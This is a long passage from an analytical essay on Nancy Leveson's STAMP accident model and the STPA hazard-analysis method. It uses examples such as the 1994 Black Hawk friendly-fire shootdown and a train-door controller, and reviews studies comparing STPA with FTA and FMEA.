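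The second building block is the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller may be a program, a person or an organisation. Instructions go down from each level to the next, and feedback comes back up. Leveson draws one for the drinking water of Ontario, Canada, where *E. coli* contaminated a small town's supply. The federal government has to establish a public health system, the province has to set up regulators and check their work, and the local utility has to put enough chlorine in the water. The utility gets a quick indication of contamination from the chlorine remaining in the water, and slower but more accurate feedback from laboratory samples. A full control structure can run from a legislature down to a single valve, with one branch for designing the system and another for operating it.

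The third is the process model, which is the controller's representation of the current state of the process it controls. In a thermostat, it may be little more than a stored temperature. An air traffic controller has a mental picture of many aircraft and where they are heading. The lander's process model included the stored touchdown signal, which was wrong. Leveson thinks most component interaction accidents come from this kind of mismatch between the model and the process.

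### The control loop and its four conditions

These pieces form a loop. The controller compares its process model with its goal and chooses an action. An actuator, such as a motor or a valve, applies the action to the controlled process. A sensor measures the result and sends the measurement to the controller, which updates its model. Outside disturbances also change the process.

To control anything, a controller must have a goal, be able to act on the process, have a model of it, and be able to observe it. Suppose that a thermostat is supposed to keep a greenhouse above 15°C by switching on a heater. On a cold night, the plants can freeze for want of any one of the four:

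| Condition | What the thermostat needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A temperature to maintain | A power cut erases the setting, so no reading counts as too cold |
| Action | A way to warm the air | The heater has run out of fuel, so switching it on does nothing |
| Model | A correct record of the greenhouse's state | The sensor sends 50, meaning 50°F (10°C), but the thermostat stores it as 50°C and leaves the heater off |
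| Observation | A way to detect the temperature | The sensor cable comes loose, and the thermostat keeps using its last reading of 20°C |

The mismatch of units is a small example of a component interaction accident. The sensor and the thermostat both work as specified, and every measurement arrives on time, but the thermostat still has a wrong model. Good observation is therefore not enough to ensure a good model. The conditions are not fully independent, though, because the loose cable also leaves the thermostat with a wrong model.

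Control can also fail because of delays. If the heater needs twenty minutes to warm the air, a thermostat that switches it on only when the temperature reaches the danger point acts too late. Leveson notes that a controller often cannot observe such delays directly and has to allow for them in advance.

### How control becomes inadequate

In STAMP, a controller may fail to give a control action that safety requires, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon, or give an unsafe action. Even when the controller gives the right action, the components below it may not carry it out. To find out why, Leveson examines each part of the control loop in turn.

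The controller's rules may be wrong from the start, or may have become wrong when something else changed. The French psychologist Jacques Leplat called the second case "asynchronous evolution". The European rocket Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4 but kept Ariane 4's navigation software, and was lost shortly after its first launch. Similarly, pacemaker designers assumed that patients would be adults lying quietly in a doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began to use pacemakers in children.

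The process model may be wrong even when everybody shares it. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown that this liquid did not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat, but their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. A protective system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which trapped the gas that the reaction was producing. The reactor exploded even though all the protective devices worked as designed.

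A correct command may still have no effect if the signal is lost, the actuator breaks or the process lacks something it needs, such as power. In STAMP, many of the failures that a fault tree would list fall into this category, but analysts also examine why the design did not prevent or tolerate them.

Some flaws appear only when there are several controllers. Leplat thought that accidents were most likely where two controllers share a process or where the areas they control meet. At one steelworks, a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When it broke, nobody repaired it, because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to do so. A similar failure led to the loss of a US Milstar military satellite. A tape of data for the launch rocket's control software contained a typing error. Each group involved in testing assumed that another group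 was testing the software with the actual tape, so none did. Giving a job to two groups can therefore be worse than giving it to one, if each is less careful because of the other.

Two controllers can also both act and contradict each other. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after the onboard collision-avoidance system and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. One crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. Either set of instructions would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it.

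Leplat cites a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, though these areas made up only a small part of the total. This fits his view, but the most difficult work may also happen in shared areas.

### Drift towards danger

A control structure can be adequate when it is new and deteriorate later. Leveson took this idea largely from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that many people create the conditions for an accident through ordinary work, under constant pressure to produce more at less cost. Each finds a quicker or cheaper way of doing something, and each saving looks harmless to the person making it. Because the pressure is always in the same direction, the organisation as a whole moves towards the limit of safe operation. Eventually, a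 normal variation in someone's behaviour is enough to cause the accident.

Leveson sees the disabled safety equipment at Bhopal this way. Over a long period, Union Carbide and its Indian subsidiary eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, without ever deciding to lower the margin of safety.

Besides the idea of drift, Leveson took from Rasmussen the view that risk management is a control problem involving every level of society. STAMP adds process models from control theory and a classification of flaws that an engineer can work through. Leveson also concludes from Rasmussen's work that, because cost-cutting is a kind of optimisation, the direction of drift should be more predictable than chance, and that an organisation that watches for drift can stop it.

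Rasmussen also thought that if someone had removed the supposed root cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it at another time. There is some evidence for this at Bhopal, where a similar but less harmful leak had occurred the year before. The claim is hard to check in general, because investigators study plants that had disasters and seldom look at plants that were under the same pressure and did not have one.

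### The Black Hawk shootdown

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the method for applying STAMP to past accidents. The analyst identifies the hazard and the constraints, draws the control structure, and works upwards from the physical equipment. At each level, the analyst asks what the controllers were responsible for, what they believed, and why their actions made sense to them.

Leveson's longest example is a friendly-fire accident over northern Iraq, where American, British, French and Turkish aircraft patrolled a no-fly zone after the 1991 Gulf War to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the zone, killing all 26 people on board. A US AWACS radar plane was directing air traffic at the time. The military knew of the hazard that a pilot might mistake a friendly aircraft for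 an enemy and fire on it, and it had a set of controls to prevent this.

Almost all the equipment worked as intended, but the helicopters could not receive the F-15s' radio transmissions, which hopped between frequencies to defeat jamming. The helicopters were also on a different frequency, and mountains blocked some of the signals. Each fighter could also send an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The lead F-15 received only about a second of a friendly response, on one setting, and nobody has fully explained why.

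The helicopter pilots had to follow the daily flight orders and report their movements, and they acted reasonably given what they knew. They were taking officers and officials from Zakhu, a village just inside the zone, to towns much deeper in it. They used the wrong identification code for the zone because the Air Force had introduced a separate code about two years earlier and the Army's copy of the orders had never included it. They were also in the zone before any fighters had searched it. The general orders prohibited this, but Army crews had an exemption that the F-15 pilots had not heard of. The helicopter pilots told the AWACS crew where they were going and believed the crew was tracking them.

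The F-15 pilots were to search the zone for hostile aircraft before other planes arrived. They believed that no friendly aircraft had entered it yet, and almost everything they had been told supported this. The daily orders gave no times for the helicopter flights, and the schedule on the pilots' kneeboards left them out. Just before the fighters entered the zone, an officer on the AWACS told them that he had no new information. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, a controller answered that his screen was clear there. After a second report, the controller confirmed a contact but did not identify it as friendly.

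The lead pilot then flew past at more than 500 miles (800 km) an hour, about 1,000 feet (300 metres) to one side. By his account he got three glances of less than 1.25 seconds each, and he identified the aircraft as Hinds, a Russian helicopter that Iraq used. His training photographs of Black Hawks had been taken from the ground, and none showed the external fuel tanks that made these two look like Hinds. When test pilots later repeated the pass, they could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each one. The second pilot radioed "Tally two". He later said he had meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation that they were Hinds.

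This explains the mistake better than the decision to shoot. The rules of engagement required the lead pilot to report an unidentified aircraft to the command officer on the AWACS, and he did not. The helicopters were slow, were flying away from the area the fighters were protecting, and posed no threat to an F-15. The lead pilot had time for another pass. Under those rules, he was a component that failed, so this was not purely a component interaction accident. Leveson mentions a possible motive: rival F-16 pilots were due in the zone ten to fifteen minutes later and might have claimed the kill. However, she considers motives unknowable.

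The command officer on the AWACS had to make sure that pilots followed the rules of engagement. He thought the helicopters had landed near the border, and he expected the fighters to ask him before firing. He overheard the lead pilot say "engaged" but took it to mean that the fighters were going down for a closer look, so he saw nothing yet to stop. The encounter lasted about seven minutes.

One AWACS controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. The formal procedure required the first to hand the helicopters over to the second at the border. Crews had stopped doing this because the helicopters usually went only as far as Zakhu, and two handovers for a few minutes' flight seemed a waste of effort. This was the kind of small, sensible shortcut Rasmussen described, and it was safe until the helicopters flew beyond Zakhu. Their pilots had given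 their destination as "Lima", the code name for the town of Irbil, but the first controller did not know the code and did not look it up. He thought they were still near the border, and the second controller had never spoken to them.

Responsibility for identifying aircraft was just as confused. The surveillance officer thought her job covered only the area south of the zone, while other controllers thought she was responsible for unknown aircraft everywhere. When the helicopters disappeared behind mountains, she marked their last known position with an arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the two controllers. He did not respond, and the arrow vanished automatically after 60 seconds. The crew had never worked together before that day. Two instructors were on board to help them, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was asleep.

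Above them, the task force's commanders had to ensure that the Army and the Air Force knew about each other's flights. The Army sent details of the helicopter mission up to the task force staff, but they never reached the Air Force planners. The mission had changed in 1991, and the officer who had linked the two services had left and nobody had taken over his duties. An F-16 squadron had asked for the helicopter schedules and collected them itself, but the F-15 squadron across the street had not. The commander of the task force often flew in the helicopters and heard their crews report to the AWACS, so he assumed that somebody was tracking them. He also flew with the F-16s, whose briefings included the helicopter times. This feedback was accurate for the F-16s, but he wrongly assumed that every squadron got the same information.

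The official account included organisational as well as individual failures. Defense Secretary William Perry listed the pilots' misidentification, the AWACS crew's inaction, problems with the identification equipment, and the failure to integrate the helicopters into the task force's operations. Leveson adds an explanation of how each error came to look reasonable, which suggests different remedies. For example, retraining the pilots would not have corrected the Army's copy of the orders. After the accident, the military fitted compatible radios, told the AWACS controllers to broadcast the helicopters' positions, and painted white stripes on the rotor blades.

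Leveson says this explanation was possible only because people outside the military, including some of the victims' relatives, had uncovered the facts themselves. Joan Piper, the mother of a victim, reported testimony that the helicopter crews had followed instructions to use the "wrong" radio frequency as a safety measure. The official report left this out. STAMP cannot supply missing evidence, but using it can lead investigators to ask the commander about radio frequencies, which the official board, whose report ran to 21 volumes, did not do. Much of the testimony came from people facing possible court-martial, so some of the beliefs they described may have been excuses.

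### Does STAMP rule anything out?

STAMP's central claim, that accidents result from inadequate control, seems true by definition. Every accident involves a state that the system should have stayed out of, so whatever should have prevented that state was missing or too weak. Leveson's list of causes is just as hard to contradict, since she writes that after any accident, one or more of them "must have occurred". Her notion of control is also very broad. In her slides it includes equipment design, maintenance, the courts, insurance, culture and self-interest. An analyst could use it to attribute even a meteorite strike on a house to inadequate control.

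A more realistic difficulty is the Aloha Airlines accident that Downer discusses, in which tiny cracks joined up in a way that engineers had good reason not to expect. Under STAMP, both this accident and the satellite's mistyped tape would count as cases of an incorrect process model, although anyone could have checked the tape. "Inadequate" therefore covers both controls that people neglected and controls that nobody at the time could have devised. This is why STAMP alone cannot settle Perrow's question of whether some accidents are unavoidable.

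One of Leveson's objections to event chains also applies to her own model. She argues that the first event in a chain is an arbitrary choice, because an analyst can always add an earlier one. A CAST analyst must also choose which constraints to state and how far up the control structure to go. For the no-fly zone, that structure reached the US President, but the detailed analysis stops at the task force.

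The idea of control also becomes looser towards the top of the diagram. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) call it a "metaphor", and think that using it well in safety management requires at least a rough set of component types, covering people, technology, organisation and information. A ministry doesn't have a set temperature or a measurable delay as a thermostat does, so some questions from control theory are useful at that level, but little of its mathematics applies.

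As a definition, STAMP rules out nothing, but Leveson attaches several testable claims to it. Two of these are that organisations under cost pressure drift in a predictable direction, and that software contributes to accidents mainly through flawed requirements, so removing coding errors will do little for safety. Leveson cites a study by Robyn Lutz of 387 software errors found during testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came mostly from flawed requirements and misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system. This result could have contradicted the claim about software, but two spacecraft are limited evidence for a general rule.

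Defenders of STAMP can also reply that an accident model is mainly a guide to where investigators should look. Event-chain models are no easier to refute, since anyone can describe any accident as a chain of events. The blog post *System safety engineering* lists Leveson's goals for her model, most of which concern what it should encourage analysts to do, such as looking beyond component failures and asking why people acted as they did. STAMP does rule out ending an investigation with "the pilot made an error" or "the valve broke", because the analyst still has to explain why the system allowed the error or the breakage to cause a loss. Leveson also rejects the idea of a single root cause.

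This is a fair defence, but it means that STAMP should be judged by its results. One of Leveson's goals is a less subjective understanding of accidents, and researchers could test whether STAMP achieves this by giving several teams the same evidence and comparing their findings. They could also test an individual finding by asking whether somebody could have made it before the accident with the information then available. Much of the Black Hawk analysis passes this second test. Anyone could have compared the two versions of the daily orders, or asked an AWACS controller what "Lima" meant. According to Piper, Army pilots had complained six months before the shootdown that fighters kept locking their radar onto the helicopters, and had said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighter pilots.

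The best protection against hindsight is to have analysts look for hazards without knowing what went wrong. Leveson reports such an experiment at a nuclear power plant. It compared STPA, the STAMP-based method for finding hazards in advance, with four older methods, including FTA and FMEA. Only STPA found an accident that, unknown to the analysts, had already happened at the plant. One plant is not much evidence, but the result cannot be explained by analysts redescribing an accident they already knew about.

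## How STPA finds hazards, step by step

Engineers get the most from STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) if they start it before they have settled the design. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method in a handbook, in four steps:

| Step | Starts from | Produces | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | What the people with a stake in the system value | Losses, hazards and safety constraints | Hazards to losses, constraints to hazards |
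| 2. Model the control structure | The constraints and any design that exists | Controllers, responsibilities, control actions and feedback | Responsibilities to constraints |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | The control actions and the hazards | Unsafe control actions, and constraints on each controller | Unsafe control actions to hazards |
| 4. Identify loss scenarios | The unsafe control actions and the control structure | Loss scenarios, which lead to design changes and tests | Scenarios to unsafe control actions, or directly to hazards |

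An engineer can use these links to trace any finding back to a loss and to see what to recheck when the design changes. Thomas uses the example of an automatic controller that opens and closes train doors, which is small enough to follow through all four steps.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The people with a stake in the system first decide which losses they want to prevent. Thomas considers three ways the doors could harm somebody: a person could fall out of the train, a closing door could hit them, or they could be unable to get out in an emergency. In the handbook's terms these are all one loss, L-1, death or injury. The analyst then lists the states of the system that could lead to it:

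- H-1: The doors close on a person in the doorway. [L-1]
- H-2: The doors are open while the train is moving or away from a platform. [L-1]
- H-3: People cannot get out of the train in an emergency. [L-1]

A hazard must be something the designers can influence and never want to happen. "The train is moving" is not a hazard, because a train that never moves is useless. "The door sensor fails" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts from particular causes may overlook less obvious ones. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since "the doors are in an unsafe state" does not specify what to prevent. They recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. The analyst can split these into more specific hazards later.

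Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a safety constraint. H-2 becomes "The doors must stay closed while the train is moving or away from a platform." Another constraint can cover what should happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if the doors open on a moving train, the system must detect this and keep people from falling out. Neither constraint specifies how to meet it, because choosing a solution this early could rule out a better one.

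Every later step depends on the list of losses. If the doors stay shut at an ordinary stop, passengers miss their station, but Thomas marks this as not hazardous because it injures nobody. A railway that cared about this could add customer dissatisfaction to the list, and the same analysis would then cover it.

### The control structure

The next step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. Here, the door controller sits above the doors and sends them two commands, open and close, each lasting as long as the doors should keep moving. A fuller diagram would put the driver and the railway's control room above the controller. The arrows represent information rather than physical wiring, and the diagram does not imply that the doors obey every command or that every sensor reading is true.

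To work out what feedback the controller needs, the analyst gives it responsibilities that follow from the constraints. The analyst then asks what the controller has to know to carry them out, and where it could get that information. With the sensors that Thomas lists in his doctoral thesis, the result looks like this:

| Responsibility | What the process model must include | Source of the information |
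|---|---|---|
| Keep the doors closed while the train is moving or away from a platform [H-2] | Whether the train is moving, and whether it is at a platform | Speed sensors, platform sensors |
| Avoid closing the doors on anyone [H-1] | Whether the doorway is clear | Light beams across the doorway, a force sensor on the door |
| Let people out in an emergency [H-3] | Whether people need to evacuate | Fire, smoke and gas sensors |

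Some flaws show up at this stage. For example, without the light beams and the force sensor, the controller would be responsible for not closing the doors on people but could not detect them.

Control and feedback can be hard to tell apart. A smoke sensor can cause the controller to open the doors, but it does not control the controller. Leveson and Thomas associate control with making decisions to achieve a goal, and usually with authority over whatever is below. They give the example of pilots, who can declare an emergency and so make air traffic control respond, but cannot give it orders. They think confusing the two seldom matters much. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will skip it in the third step, but in the fourth step will ask what happens when feedback is missing or late, and should find the same problems.

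### Unsafe control actions

A command to open the doors is right at a platform and may be deadly at full speed. The analyst therefore goes through each control action and asks in what context it would lead to a hazard. There are four ways this can happen:

1. The controller does not provide the control action.
2. The controller provides it.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
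4. The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action (UCA) as a sentence with five parts. Here is one of each type for the doors, with each row forming a sentence:

| | Source | Type | Control action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The door controller | does not provide | the open command | when the train has stopped and people need to evacuate | [H-3] |
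| UCA-2 | The door controller | provides | the open command | while the train is moving | [H-2] |
| UCA-3 | The door controller | provides too late | the open command | more than TBD seconds after the train stops in an emergency | [H-3] |
| UCA-4 | The door controller | stops providing too soon | the close command | before the doors have fully closed for departure | [H-2] |

"TBD" means "to be determined" and marks a figure the engineers still have to set. Negating a UCA gives a constraint on the controller. For example, UCA-2 becomes "The door controller must not provide the open command while the train is moving."

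The context in an unsafe control action (UCA) has to be the actual state of the train, which may differ from the controller's process model. "The door controller provides the open command when it wrongly registers the train as stopped" confuses the unsafe action with one of its possible causes, which belong in the fourth step. A UCA also stays in the analysis when a safeguard exists. A mechanical lock might hold the doors shut at speed, but it might also fail, and the controller shouldn't give the command in either case.

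The fourth type applies only to commands that last for some time. Thomas's version of the controller has separate commands to stop opening and stop closing, so in that version UCA-4 would be a stop command given too early. STPA originally had no category for commands that continue for too long. It gained one in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed cases that analysts had missed.

Leveson and Thomas now call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives has a beginning and perhaps an end. But an analyst can still overlook unsafe control actions that fall within the four types.

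### Contexts as combinations of variables

The four types tell an analyst what to ask about a context, but not which contexts to consider. Thomas wrote in 2013 that analysts had been finding these ad hoc, and proposed a formal definition. An unsafe control action consists of four items,

(S, T, CA, C),

where S is the controller, T is either "provided" or "not provided", CA is the control action and C is the context. A context is a combination of conditions, each of which gives a value to one variable, such as "train motion = moving". The four items make up an unsafe control action only if they lead to one of the listed hazards. T has just two values because Thomas deals with timing in extra columns and with duration through the separate stop commands.

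The hazards supply the variables. For the open command, the analyst needs to know whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency and whether the train is at a platform. Three yes/no variables give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 contexts for each control action, and *n* of them give 2ⁿ. Thomas fits the eight contexts for providing the open command into four rows:

| Train moving? | Emergency? | At a platform? | Contexts covered | Hazardous to open the doors? |
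|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | 4 | Yes |
| No | Yes | Doesn't matter | 2 | No |
| No | No | No | 1 | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No |

A separate table covers the contexts in which the controller does not provide the open command. It adds a fourth variable, the state of the doorway, because the doors may have closed on somebody. This raises the number of contexts to 16, which fit into five rows.

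Comparing the two tables can expose conflicts. For a given control action and context, let HP mean that providing the action is hazardous, HNP that not providing it is hazardous, and R that the controller's rules require it. Safe rules must satisfy both

HP ⇒ not R

and

HNP ⇒ R.

If HP and HNP are both true in some context, no rule can satisfy both conditions, and the controller has no safe choice. A fire on a moving train nearly creates this conflict, because people could fall out if the doors open and choke on smoke if they stay closed. Thomas avoids it by assuming that passengers can walk through to the next carriage. In his thesis, he also assumes that if a person is caught in the doors of a train stopped away from a platform, it is best to keep the doors closed and alert the crew. Software can detect such conflicts, but engineers usually have to resolve them, often by changing something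 other than the doors.

The number of contexts grows quickly with more detail. Thomas's more detailed table for the doors has ten sensor readings: two for the doorway, three for speed, two for the platform, and one each for fire, smoke and gas. If each has two values, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 contexts for each control action. Thomas thinks it would be unreasonable to ask engineers to analyse a table this large.

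Analysts can shrink the table by choosing broader variables. A single variable for "emergency" replaces the fire, smoke and gas readings, which reduces eight combinations to two. Speed can take any number of values, but for the doors it matters only whether it is zero. The values still have to cover every case. "Open" and "closed", for example, leave out a half-open door. Analysts can also merge rows by marking a variable "doesn't matter", as in the table above, where four contexts share the first row.

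Software can do much of the remaining work. An analyst can write a rule such as "opening the doors while the train is moving leads to H-2", and a tool then fills in every row the rule applies to. The tool also flags rows where rules conflict or no rule applies. Thomas reports using a few simple rules to fill tables with hundreds of rows. For larger tables, he has engineers judge only the short, general version. They also specify how the sensor readings determine its variables, such as which readings from the three speed sensors count as "stopped". The software then generates the detailed table and condenses it into requirements that people can check.

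Thomas describes the engineers' remaining work as a "trimming exercise", in which they delete harmless combinations and never need to add dangerous ones. This is true only if they have chosen the right variables. Suppose a train stops with a platform on its left, and the controller opens the doors on the right. The table above has "yes" for "At a platform?", so it lists opening the doors as safe, although passengers could step out onto the track. Thomas acknowledges in his thesis that the procedure still relies on the analyst to identify the relevant variables. But it puts them in a list, where a reviewer is more likely to notice that one is missing.

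### Loss scenarios

The fourth step is to work out why a controller might act unsafely, and how the doors could open at the wrong time even if the controller acts safely. The analyst adds sensors and actuators to the diagram and works backwards from each UCA to find the flaws that STAMP describes, such as wrong rules or a wrong process model. If the process model is wrong, the analyst also has to explain what was wrong with the feedback, or why the controller misinterpreted it.

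Leveson and Thomas insist on full scenarios rather than lists of single causes such as "speed sensor fails" or "loss of power". Such a list would in effect be an FMEA, and analysts could easily overlook how several factors combine.

Finding scenarios, the fourth step, was less structured than finding unsafe control actions, the third. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) reports the complaint that it "feels ad-hoc" by comparison. Analysts worked from a diagram of the control loop annotated with possible flaws. Beginners could get stuck, the results were repetitive, and reviewers had no clear way to find gaps.

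Thomas's newer approach sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop something goes wrong. Each class has a template for the analyst to fill in. For UCA-2, in which the controller provides the open command while the train is moving, the four scenarios and some possible explanations are:

| Class | Scenario | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The feedback correctly shows that the train is moving, but the controller provides the open command | A smoke alarm triggers an emergency rule that does not check the speed |
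| 2. Feedback | The train is moving, but the feedback does not show it | The wheels lock during braking and slide on wet rails, so the sensors correctly report that they are not turning |
| 3. Command path | The controller does not provide the open command, but the doors receive one | A command sent at the station is delayed and arrives after the train has left |
| 4. Doors | The doors receive no open command, but they open anyway | A passenger forces them apart |

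None of these explanations requires a broken part, though Thomas also has the analyst look for failures, such as a dead speed sensor. The templates vary with the type of unsafe control action. In UCA-1, the controller should open the doors in an emergency but does not. The command-path scenario for UCA-1 is that the controller provides the open command but the doors do not receive it. The four types and four classes give 16 templates.

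The analyst looks for remedies before adding more detail. A mechanical lock that held the doors shut while the wheels were turning would deal with the emergency rule, the delayed command and the passenger. It would not help if the wheels locked on wet rails, because they would stop turning while the train was still moving, so the train might also need a way of measuring speed that does not depend on the wheels. The door lock would need its own analysis, since it could jam and trap people inside (H-3).

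Thomas also has a useful technique for finding causes that involve no failure, which is to ask what would make a working sensor produce the misleading output. A wheel sensor reports zero when the wheel is not turning, so engineers would ask how a wheel can stand still on a moving train. Thomas shows that the same technique would have exposed the false landing signal on Mars Polar Lander, though he already knew the answer.

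The four classes cover the whole control loop, so a reviewer can easily see if the analyst has skipped part of it. Checking whether the explanations within a class are complete is harder. Analysts get these explanations from experts on the system or by going through a general model of a controller piece by piece. On one real project, the experts took less than 15 minutes to suggest some.

In another tutorial, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, Thomas (2024) says that trials over eight years have always turned up scenarios that people had overlooked. Many of these trials involved Thomas or students at MIT, and a second look at a system may find something new whatever the method. He acknowledges that the new approach has more rules and takes longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to carry out.

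### What STPA leaves out

A control structure shows which commands and information can pass between parts, but usually not where the parts are or how a fire would spread between them. Perrow considered this kind of physical closeness a mark of complex systems. On the train, the cables of the smoke sensor and the door motor run side by side, so one fire under the floor could burn through both, but the control structure would not show that the cables are close together.

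STPA also leaves out probability, which is a more disputed omission. It is a worst-case method, so an unsafe control action (UCA) stays on the list however unlikely it is to cause harm. Leveson and Thomas argue that nobody can know the likelihood of a hazard before a detailed design exists, or even afterwards if the system depends heavily on software. Past experience is little help when a new system differs much from older ones, and people are bad at estimating the likelihood of unusual events. Leveson and Thomas say that real projects often dismiss hazards early as "marginal" or extremely unlikely, although STPA finds plausible ways for them to occur.

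Thomas also argues that nobody has data on how often a software requirement is wrong. If engineers know a requirement is wrong, they should correct it instead of estimating a probability. If they do not know, any figure other than 0% or 100% only shows that they have not finished their work. In *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees*, Leveson (2024) asks whether a bad number is worse than none. She adds that engineers cannot simply attach probabilities to STPA's scenarios, and that traditional methods get their numbers by leaving out design errors and software.

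Thomas is right about known errors, but his argument about unknown ones would also rule out useful probabilities. Probabilities are often useful because people lack knowledge. A patient either has a disease or does not, but a doctor can still sensibly put the chance at 20% and use that to decide whether to order a test. Similarly, a requirement that three teams have checked is less likely to be wrong than one that somebody copied out in a hurry, and this matters to a manager who has time to review only one of them.

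Risk analysts complain that STPA's findings are hard to rank without probabilities. A large analysis can produce more scenarios than a project can afford to address. Suppose two remedies for the doors cost the same, and each would save one life whenever its scenario occurred. If one scenario occurs once in 10 years and the other once in 10,000 years, the first remedy saves a thousand times as many lives. STPA would list both scenarios without indicating which is more likely.

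Leveson and Thomas reply that engineers can rank findings by the losses they trace back to. This helps when some scenarios kill people and others only delay a train. But all three door hazards lead to the same loss, so every scenario in this example would rank equally. Leveson suggests ranking findings by how much people can control or mitigate them. That is useful for planning, but a scenario that is easy to prevent may almost never happen.

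Ranking matters less early in a project, when changing a requirement may cost almost nothing and engineers can deal with most scenarios as they find them. It matters more once the trains are running and every change is expensive. Engineers could then estimate frequencies for the scenarios on which they have data, but this would favour the familiar ones. A railway may know how often its door motors fail but have no figure for a flawed emergency rule, so if it ranked only the scenarios with figures, it would spend its money on the motors.

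## Does STPA find what other methods miss?

Leveson and Thomas claim in the *STPA Handbook* that their method has been compared many times with older ones, including FTA, and that each time STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods found. They write that it also found many more, often involving software or no failure at all, and that in some cases there had been an accident the analysts had not heard about and only STPA found its cause.

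One claim about STPA is that a team using it will find every real problem that an equally good team would find with an older method, such as FMEA. Another is that the team using STPA will find real problems that the other team misses. A single real problem found only with the older method would disprove the first claim but not the second. An engineer who believes both claims can drop FMEA, while one who believes only the second should use both methods.

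A good test would give separate teams the same documents and the same amount of time, and the teams would have equal experience with their assigned methods. It would need several teams per method to distinguish the effect of the method from the skill of the analysts. It would also need an independent list of the system's real problems for counting misses and false alarms. Such a test would be expensive, and published comparisons tend to omit part of it.

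### Students with three methods

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FTA and FMEA using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Three groups of seven used each method once, on a different system each time: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each system was therefore analysed once with each method, so that an easy system or a talented group would not favour one method throughout. For each method, the groups had two hours of training and then two hours to use it. Only five students had any background in safety analysis, and it was in FTA or FMEA.

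At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of requirements that the software had to meet to be safe. The means over the three systems were:

| Measure | FTA | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements reported ("recall") | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of all types of requirement reported ("coverage") | 40.0% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Time taken | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

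The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant (p = 0.001 for STPA against FTA, and 0.021 against FMEA), as was the extra time STPA took. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, but rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA.

Some of STPA's lead over FMEA comes from the extra time its groups spent. They found a 36% larger share of the requirements but worked 23% longer, so they found only about 10% more per minute. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with a later deadline.

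The recall figures are weaker evidence than they look. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements reported with one method by the number reported with all three. They had no independent list of what the systems needed, so any requirement a group wrote down counted, whether or not it mattered. The three means add up to exactly 100%. If two groups had reported the same requirement and the total had counted it only once, the sum would have been higher. So either the lists had nothing in common, and STPA missed everything the other two methods found, or the total counted shared requirements more than once. In the second case, recall measures only each method's share of the total and cannot show whether STPA found what the others did.

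Coverage is a better test of the first claim. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as missing input or missing feedback, partly using Leveson's own list of control flaws. The STPA groups covered 70% of the types found, so on average the other methods found 30% that STPA missed. The participants were beginners with limited time, and each average came from only three reports. Experts might have missed less, but the result does not support the claim that STPA finds everything.

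### Two engineers and a braking system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) used more experienced analysts in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They studied a system that warns a driver of a likely crash ahead and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA and listed 22 hazards. Armin Beer then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without looking at Sulaman's results, and listed 21. By their rough estimate, the two analyses took about the same time.

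The two lists overlapped by about half. Two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so 11 entries on Sulaman's list corresponded to 13 on Beer's. That left 11 hazards found only with STPA and 8 found only with FMEA, or 30 distinct hazards altogether. (The article's text gives 9 for STPA alone, but its table lists 11.)

In Sulaman's analysis, only STPA revealed several ways the car could brake unnecessarily and the danger that the engine might not switch off during automatic braking. In Beer's analysis, only FMEA revealed that an attacker could impersonate a measuring device and that the car might fail to switch from automatic to manual braking because the software mishandled its event queue. It is surprising that STPA missed the switching failure. STPA is meant for interactions such as a driver taking over from an automatic controller, and an analyst who asks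 what happens when the driver's command has no effect ought to find this failure.

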